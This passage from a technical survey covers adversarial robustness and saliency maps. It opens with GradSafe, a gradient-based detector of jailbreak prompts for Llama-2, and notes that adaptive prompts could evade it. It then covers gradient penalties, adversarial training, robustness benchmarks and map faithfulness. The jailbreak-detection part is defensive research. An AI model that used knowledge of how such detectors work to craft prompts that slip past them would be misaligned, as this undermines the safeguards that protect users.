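Researchers have also used gradients to detect jailbreaks, prompts written to make a language model answer requests it would normally refuse. *GradSafe* (Xie, Fang and colleagues, 2024) pairs the prompt with a response that agrees to help and computes the gradient of the loss for that response. It takes this gradient with respect to the model's weights rather than the input, as in training, but doesn't update the weights. The gradient shows how the weights would have to change to make the agreement more likely.

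Jailbreak prompts make these gradients similar on certain weights, which Xie and colleagues call safety-critical parameters. Safe prompts produce different patterns. The detector can therefore classify a new prompt by its gradient on those weights, without a separate model trained to recognise harmful text.

Xie and colleagues applied GradSafe to Llama-2, a language model from Meta, without further training. On two sets of test prompts, ToxicChat and XSTest, GradSafe outperformed Llama Guard, which Meta had fine-tuned on a large data set to detect unsafe content.

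Llama-2 dates from 2023, so this comparison is weak evidence about current models. Detection rates on existing collections also don't measure how well the detector handles prompts written to evade it. An adaptive test would look for prompts that still get a harmful answer but have gradients similar to those of safe prompts.

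## Training classifiers to have small or stable input gradients

A developer can make a classifier harder to fool by training it so that its loss rises less steeply around each training image, whereas detecting or cleaning adversarial inputs leaves the classifier itself unchanged. This training also usually makes the classifier's saliency maps much clearer.

### Penalties on the input gradient

The most direct method adds the size of the input gradient to the loss. Drucker and LeCun introduced it in 1992 as double backpropagation, with the aim of improving accuracy on new data, not resisting attacks. Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), in *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*, write the loss over N training examples as

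(1/N) Σᵢ [L(f(xᵢ), yᵢ) + λ‖∇L(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)‖₂²]

where ∇ is the derivative with respect to the input and λ sets the weight of the penalty. One backward pass finds the input gradient, and another finds how its squared length depends on the weights. In 2017, Ross and Doshi-Velez used a gradient penalty against adversarial examples. According to Lunk and colleagues, it improved both robustness and interpretability.

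A classifier can lower the penalty by scaling up its score, without becoming more robust. For the four-input classifier at (1, 1, 1, 1), the loss gradient is the score gradient (3, −1, 0.5, 0) times p − 1, or −0.38, so its squared length is 1.46. If we multiply the score by 10, p rises from 0.62 to 0.993 and p − 1 shrinks to −0.007. The squared length of the loss gradient falls to 0.05, although the same perturbations still flip the prediction. Here the penalty encourages gradient masking. Training examples near the decision boundary counteract this effect, because p stays close to 0.5 there and larger weights raise the penalty.

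### The penalty implied by an attack

Training against an attacker leads to a similar penalty. If g is the input gradient of the loss, an attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of ε can raise the loss by about ε‖g‖₁. The fast gradient sign method is based on this first-order approximation. Minimising the worst-case loss is therefore approximately the same as minimising the ordinary loss plus ε‖g‖₁.

Gong, Dou and Farnia (2024), in *Structured Gradient-based Interpretations via Norm-Regularized Adversarial Training*, extend the argument to attackers who pay a price h(δ) for each perturbation. The penalty is then the largest value of g·δ − h(δ), known as the Fenchel conjugate of h. A developer can choose the price to get a particular penalty:

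| Rule for the attacker | Penalty on the gradient |
|---|---|
| Each pixel may change by at most ε | ε‖g‖₁ |
| A perturbation costs ‖δ‖₂²/(4ε) | ε‖g‖₂² |
| The change to each image patch has an ℓ2 length of at most ε | ε times the sum of the patches' gradient lengths |
| Each pixel changes by up to ε₁ for free, and the excess e costs e²/(4ε₂) | ε₁‖g‖₁ + ε₂‖g‖₂² |

Double backpropagation uses the penalty in the second row. The patch rule favours gradients concentrated in a few patches, so saliency maps should show connected regions instead of scattered dots.

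For a linear classifier with two classes, y = 1 and y = −1, no approximation is necessary. Goodfellow and colleagues show that the worst-case loss has a simple form, which with these labels is

ln(1 + exp(ε‖w‖₁ − y(w·x + b)))

The term ε‖w‖₁ is inside the loss, so unlike an ordinary ℓ1 penalty on the weights, it matters less as the classifier becomes more confident in the right answer. Goodfellow and colleagues found that even an ℓ1 penalty with a coefficient of 0.0025 on the first layer of a maxout network left the error on the training digits above 5%. Smaller coefficients allowed training to succeed but did not improve accuracy on new digits. Training on adversarial examples with ε = 0.25 worked well on the same task.

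For deep networks, the first-order approximation becomes less accurate as ε grows. Gong and colleagues show that if the gradient changes by at most K times the distance moved, the approximation error is at most K/2 times the squared ℓ2 length of the perturbation. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 allows it to move an ℓ2 distance of up to 1.74. The bound is then about 1.5K, compared with 0.02K for a budget of 1/255. A ReLU network has no finite K because its gradient can jump.

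The formula's error can be large. When the four-input classifier's score is multiplied by 10 and ε = 0.2, the formula predicts that an attack will raise the loss by 0.06, but the actual rise is 4.01.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training avoids the formula by attacking the network during training. It looks for the weights θ that solve

minimise over θ: E[max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y)]

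where E is the average over the training data. In practice, training alternates between the two problems:

1. Take a batch of training images.
2. With the weights fixed, search for the perturbation of each image that raises the loss most.
3. With the perturbed images fixed, adjust the weights to lower the loss for the original labels.
4. Repeat with the next batch, using new attacks on the updated network.

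Szegedy and colleagues had already trained on a mixture of ordinary and adversarial images, but their slow search for perturbations made large experiments difficult. The fast gradient sign method made this training practical. Goodfellow and colleagues gave equal weight to the loss on each image and on its perturbed copy. On MNIST with ε = 0.25, this cut a maxout network's error under attack from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training with two kinds of random noise of the same size gave almost no protection, with error rates of 86.2% and 90.4%.

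Adversarial training also reduced the error on unaltered digits from 0.94% to 0.84%. The network's weights became more localised and easier to interpret, an early sign of adversarial training's effect on saliency maps. However, the network's average confidence in its wrong predictions was still high, at 81.4%, when an attack succeeded, and the test used the same one-step attack as the training.

Mądry and colleagues used projected gradient descent (PGD) for the inner search in 2017. *Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks* (Zhang and Zhu, 2019) shows why the choice of attack matters. On Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, a network trained with the one-step attack classified 66.2% of unaltered images correctly, but its accuracy under PGD was only 0.01%. A network trained with PGD had 54.4% accuracy on unaltered images and 14.3% under PGD. One-step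 training did better on CIFAR-10, where it gave 34.3% accuracy under PGD, compared with 44.8% for PGD training.

### Robust accuracy in 2026 and its cost

In April 2026 the highest robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 leaderboard of RobustBench was 73.71%, for an ℓ∞ budget of 8 brightness steps. These are some of its entries:

| Network | Clean accuracy | Best known robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.0% |
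| Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| WideResNet-94-16, 2024, with 300 million synthetic images | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| A similar network with the MeanSparse operator, 2024 | 93.60% | 73.10% |
| MixedNUTS, a mixture of a robust and an ordinary network, 2024 | 95.19% | 69.71% |

The MeanSparse network looked better at first, with 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack, but this fell to 73.10% when the attack replaced the gradient of the added operator with an approximation. *RobustBench*, the paper that introduced the leaderboard, invites outside researchers to submit adaptive attacks so that defences don't become tuned to AutoAttack.

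*Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, 2024) reports a record ImageNet accuracy of 71.0% under AutoAttack, from a model with one billion parameters trained on one billion images. The model was trained only against ℓ∞ attacks, but it also beat the previous best results for ℓ∞-trained models by about 14 percentage points against ℓ2 attacks and about 13 against ℓ1 attacks.

Robustness usually costs accuracy on unaltered images. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, measured this cost for 186 robust networks from RobustBench. The table gives averages, with gaps in percentage points:

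| Data and budget | Clean accuracy | Gap to an ordinary network of the same or similar design | Gap to the best ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | 91.8% | 3.5 | 7.7 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 87.5% | 7.6 | 12.0 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 66.6% | 17.5 | 29.5 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | 73.1% | 8.5 | 17.9 |

The gap between a robust network and the best ordinary one overstates the effect of adversarial training, because the two networks can also differ in design. The gap between similar networks may understate it, because Bunzel found an exact match for only about half of the robust networks and sometimes had to use a smaller ordinary one. Many of the robust networks also trained on extra synthetic images that the ordinary ones did not have.

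The leading CIFAR-10 network is only about one point less accurate on unaltered images than RobustBench's ordinary network, but it is much larger and needed 6,000 times as many synthetic images as CIFAR-10 has training images. Robust training therefore sacrifices less accuracy than it once did but requires more data and computing power. Attacks within the perturbation budget still make the network misclassify about a fifth of the images it would otherwise classify correctly.

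The inner search makes training slower. With seven PGD steps, each batch needs seven forward and backward passes through the network to build the perturbations and one more to update the weights, so training takes about eight times as much computation. One-step training only doubles the computation. *SORA* (2026) is designed to make one-step training reliable without tuning it to each data set. On PathMNIST, a set of medical images, an earlier one-step method called N-FGSM had a robust accuracy of 1.90%, and SORA had 35.54%. On ImageNet-100, a subset of ImageNet, N-FGSM had 15.52% and SORA had 18.56%.

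### Saliency maps that resemble the image

In a robust network's gradient map, structures from the photograph replace the usual scattered dots. Etmann and colleagues measure the resemblance with a quantity they call alignment:

α(x) = |x·∇S(x)| / ‖∇S(x)‖₂

where S is the score of the predicted class. For an image of a given length, alignment is greatest when the gradient is a scaled copy of the image.

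A linear classifier with the score w·x shows why alignment and robustness might rise together. The distance from x to the decision boundary is |w·x|/‖w‖₂, which is also the alignment. If the score includes a constant, the two are no longer equal. The four-input classifier, whose constant is −2, has an alignment of 2.5/3.2 = 0.78 at (1, 1, 1, 1) but a distance to the boundary of only 0.5/3.2 = 0.16.

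Etmann and colleagues prove that the score S of a ReLU network is also the sum of x·∇S and a term from the biases. If the bias term is small, a network that is hard to fool must have high alignment. With several classes, the result applies to the difference between the top score and the score of the nearest competing class.

They tested the connection by training 16 networks on MNIST and several versions of ResNet-50 on ImageNet with different strengths of double backpropagation. For each network, they attacked 1,000 images and compared the median distance to the decision boundary with the median alignment. The two rose together on ImageNet, but on MNIST alignment rose at first and then levelled off as the bias terms grew.

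For individual ImageNet photographs, alignment had no visible relation to distance from the decision boundary, so a clear map doesn't mean that a particular photograph is hard to attack.

Alignment also measures only how closely a gradient map resembles the image, not how well it explains the classification. A map that copied the image would have the highest possible alignment whatever the class. Adebayo and colleagues warned about similar maps produced by edge detectors. Etmann and colleagues caution against treating alignment as interpretability. In images of digits, for example, blank pixels have the value zero and so add nothing to x·∇S, even if the network uses the absence of ink as evidence.

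Zhang and Zhu checked whether robust networks really use the features that their maps highlight. In SmoothGrad maps, adversarially trained networks responded mainly to the contours of objects, and ordinary networks gave noisier maps. To compare this with the networks' behaviour, Zhang and Zhu redrew the test images in other artistic styles, which destroys most of the texture but keeps the overall shapes. The second number in each cell is the accuracy on redrawn images whose originals the network had classified correctly:

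| Training | Caltech-256: original, redrawn | Tiny ImageNet: original, redrawn |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 83.3%, 16.8% | 72.0%, 7.3% |
| Ordinary, undertrained | 69.0%, 9.8% | 60.4%, 7.2% |
| Adversarial, ℓ∞ | 66.4%, 19.8% | 54.4%, 18.8% |
| Adversarial, ℓ2 | 69.8%, 21.6% | 58.2%, 20.4% |

The undertrained network serves as a control. Its accuracy on the original images was closer to the robust networks' accuracy, but it did no better than the fully trained ordinary network on the redrawn images, so lower accuracy alone can't explain why the robust networks did better on them. The robust networks depended less on texture, as their maps suggested, but all of the networks misclassified most of the redrawn images.

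### Sparse gradients from the ℓ1 term

The ℓ1 penalty may explain why robust networks' maps are sparse, with most of the gradient in a few pixels, which alignment doesn't explain. Suppose a classifier must give a score of 1 to an image in which feature A has the value 1 and feature B has the value 0.5. The weights (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.4) both produce this score. The first pair has the smaller ℓ1 norm (1 compared with 1.2), and the second has the smaller ℓ2 norm (0.89 compared with 1). An ℓ1 penalty therefore drops feature B, while an ℓ2 penalty spreads the weight over both features.

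Lunk and colleagues extend this reasoning to networks with one hidden layer of ReLUs and two classes. Their network f minimises

average loss + ε × TV + λ × (half the sum of the squared weights)

The second term, a form of total variation, is the average amount by which an attacker with budget ε can push the output towards the other class, divided by ε. As ε shrinks, this ratio approaches the dual norm of the gradient, which is the ℓ1 norm for an ℓ∞ attacker.

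The theorem describes what happens as the number of training examples n and the number of neurons grow without limit while ε and λ shrink to zero. Some sequence of ever larger trained networks then converges to a classifier with the lowest possible expected loss. Among all such classifiers, it minimises

(average of ‖∇f(x)‖₁ over the data) + α × (complexity of f)

Here α is the limit of λ/ε, and complexity is the smallest squared-weight penalty with which a network of unlimited width can represent f. Lunk and colleagues expect the gradient of such a classifier to be zero at many inputs and sparse at inputs near the decision boundary.

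The result depends on several assumptions:

- The data have a continuous density that is positive everywhere in the region studied.
- A function of finite complexity achieves the lowest possible expected loss.
- ε and λ shrink in a fixed proportion, and slowly enough compared with the growth of the data and the network. For example, the number of neurons can equal n while ε and λ both fall as n^(−1/3).
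- Training comes very close to the best possible weights.

Photographs probably fail the first condition, since most arrangements of pixels never occur as photographs. The objective also matches standard adversarial training only for certain losses, which do not include the usual cross-entropy. The theorem proves that the limit balances a small ℓ1 norm against complexity. It does not prove that a given share of the gradient's entries is zero, and the step from a small ℓ1 norm to sparsity relies on how ℓ1 penalties behave in simpler models.

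Experiments on deeper networks support the proposed mechanism. Lunk and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with different values of ε, using five random starts for each, and examined existing ResNet-50 networks for ImageNet. Networks trained with larger ε had gradients with smaller ℓ1 norms and more entries close to zero. On CIFAR-10, even an ε too small to noticeably reduce clean accuracy had this effect.

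Shrinking the whole gradient pushes more entries below any fixed threshold, so counting small entries cannot by itself show sparsity. Lunk and colleagues therefore also measured Hoyer sparsity, which depends on the ratio of the ℓ1 and ℓ2 norms and does not change when the gradient shrinks uniformly. Hoyer sparsity also rose with the training budget, but not under ℓ2 adversarial training or stronger weight decay. This pattern is what one would expect if the ℓ1 term caused the increase.

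The sparsity of the maps and the networks' use of shapes seem to have partly different causes. In Zhang and Zhu's experiments, networks trained against ℓ2 attacks classified redrawn images at least as accurately as those trained against ℓ∞ attacks. A network can therefore learn to rely less on texture without the ℓ1 penalty.

### Smoothing the feature maps

Sparse saliency maps can leave out parts of an object. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* combines adversarial training with a block that smooths the network's feature maps. The block blurs each channel with a Gaussian filter, recombines the channels with learned weights, and adds the result to the original feature maps to preserve fine detail. It is placed after the network's first convolutional or residual block.

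These are the results for plain gradient maps on CIFAR-10 and Imagenette. Each cell gives CIFAR-10 first:

| Measure | Ordinary | Adversarial | Adversarial with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 90.9%, 96.3% | 80.5%, 70.8% | 80.8%, 66.6% |
| Accuracy under PGD | 4.8%, 1.6% | 54.3%, 12.2% | 53.9%, 13.5% |
| Sparsity (higher is sparser) | 0.49, 0.51 | 0.68, 0.53 | 0.67, 0.54 |
| Relative output instability (lower is better) | 2.33, 2.74 | 2.55, 2.88 | 2.54, 2.77 |
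| Faithfulness in a removal test (higher is better) | 0.20, 0.13 | 0.23, 0.13 | 0.24, 0.19 |

Adversarial training made maps more stable under random noise added to the image, and smoothing improved this further. The instability measure in the table gives a different result because it divides the change in the map by the change in the class scores. Adversarial training makes the scores change less, so this ratio can rise even if the map is as stable as before. Smoothing recovered part of the loss on Imagenette but very little on CIFAR-10.

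The 65 graduate students in the study preferred the smoothed maps. On a five-point scale for how well the maps explained the decision, they gave 2.08 to maps from ordinary training, 2.99 to maps from adversarial training and 3.33 to the smoothed maps. When they saw all three maps together, 58% found the smoothed map easiest to understand, 27% the adversarially trained network's map and 15% the ordinary network's map.

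Their trust in the classifications also rose, from 2.02 to 3.08 and 3.14. Yet on the study's two data sets, CIFAR-10 and a set of clothing images, the adversarially trained networks misclassified about twice as many unaltered images as the ordinary networks did. A clearer map can therefore increase trust in a less accurate classifier.

### Whether clearer maps are more faithful

The removal test in the table is a deletion test that measures how quickly accuracy falls. Robust networks mostly scored slightly higher than ordinary ones. For integrated gradients, the gain was larger on CIFAR-10 (from 0.42 to 0.49) and Imagenette (from 0.33 to 0.40), but the score fell from 0.32 to 0.31 on the clothing images.

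However, comparing scores across networks is risky because missing pixels may affect one network less than another, regardless of their maps. Removing random pixels from each network's input images would show how much of the difference in scores comes from the maps.

McClure, Moraczewski and colleagues (2023), in *Improving the Interpretability of fMRI Decoding Using Deep Neural Networks*, compared maps with a known answer by creating artificial brain images in three classes. Each class had one active region that was unique to it, two that were each shared with one other class, and three that appeared in every class. A good map should give the unique region the most weight and ignore the regions that all the classes share. The researchers scored each map by its correlation with the difference between the class's pattern and the average pattern.

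Some classifiers had similar accuracy but produced maps of very different quality. Adversarial training improved the maps of both linear models and deep networks. McClure and colleagues also found improvements on real brain scans, where they estimated the correct map from each participant's data.

The gradients of ordinary networks may be poor explanations that adversarial training makes more accurate, or they may have been accurate all along, and training changed which features the network uses. The known answer in McClure and colleagues' test describes which regions carry information about the class, but a classifier might not use all of them. A map that misses one of these regions could therefore be accurate if the classifier ignores that region.

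The result for linear models favours the second interpretation. The gradient of a linear model already describes it exactly, so training can improve that map only by changing the model. Zhang and Zhu's redrawn images show that training changed the networks' behaviour as well as their maps. If Ilyas and colleagues are right that ordinary networks use predictive patterns people don't notice, a map that looks like noise may be correct.

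Some evidence also supports the first interpretation. A gradient describes a network's response only to small changes in the input, but it stays accurate for larger changes if the network is closer to linear. Sotoudeh and Thakur found that networks trained to resist attacks were more linear around an image. In Etmann and colleagues' ImageNet experiments, gradient times input accounted for a larger share of the score difference, and the biases for a smaller one, as the networks became more robust. On MNIST, the share from gradient times input eventually fell from nearly all of the difference to less than half, so the improvement depends on the task.

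The two interpretations are compatible, since training can both change the features a network uses and make its gradient accurate over a greater distance. Researchers could measure the second effect by repeating Bilodeau and colleagues' test of whether attributions predict the effect of changing a feature, using robust networks.

Retraining a network avoids the error introduced by editing its gradient map afterward. In one example from Gong and colleagues, making an ordinary network's gradient map sparse after computing it reduced the map's score on a fidelity test by more than 82%. A retrained network's map is still its true gradient, but it explains only that network. A hospital that uses an ordinary classifier therefore can't explain that classifier's decisions with the clearer maps of a robust one.

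Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics*, use robust networks to help explain ordinary classifiers in a different way. They look for a realistic altered image to which the ordinary classifier gives a different label:

1. An image generator produces a series of images leading from the original to an example of the other class.
2. An optimiser adjusts the series so that the internal features of a robust network change as smoothly as possible from one image to the next.
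3. The optimiser then moves the end of the series closer to the original while the ordinary classifier still assigns it the new label.

The robust features steer the search away from imperceptible perturbations. Zaher and colleagues report better results than earlier methods on three image data sets. However, an ordinary classifier may depend on the patterns that this search avoids. The final image would then show an understandable change that alters the label, but leave out the faint patterns that led to the original decision.
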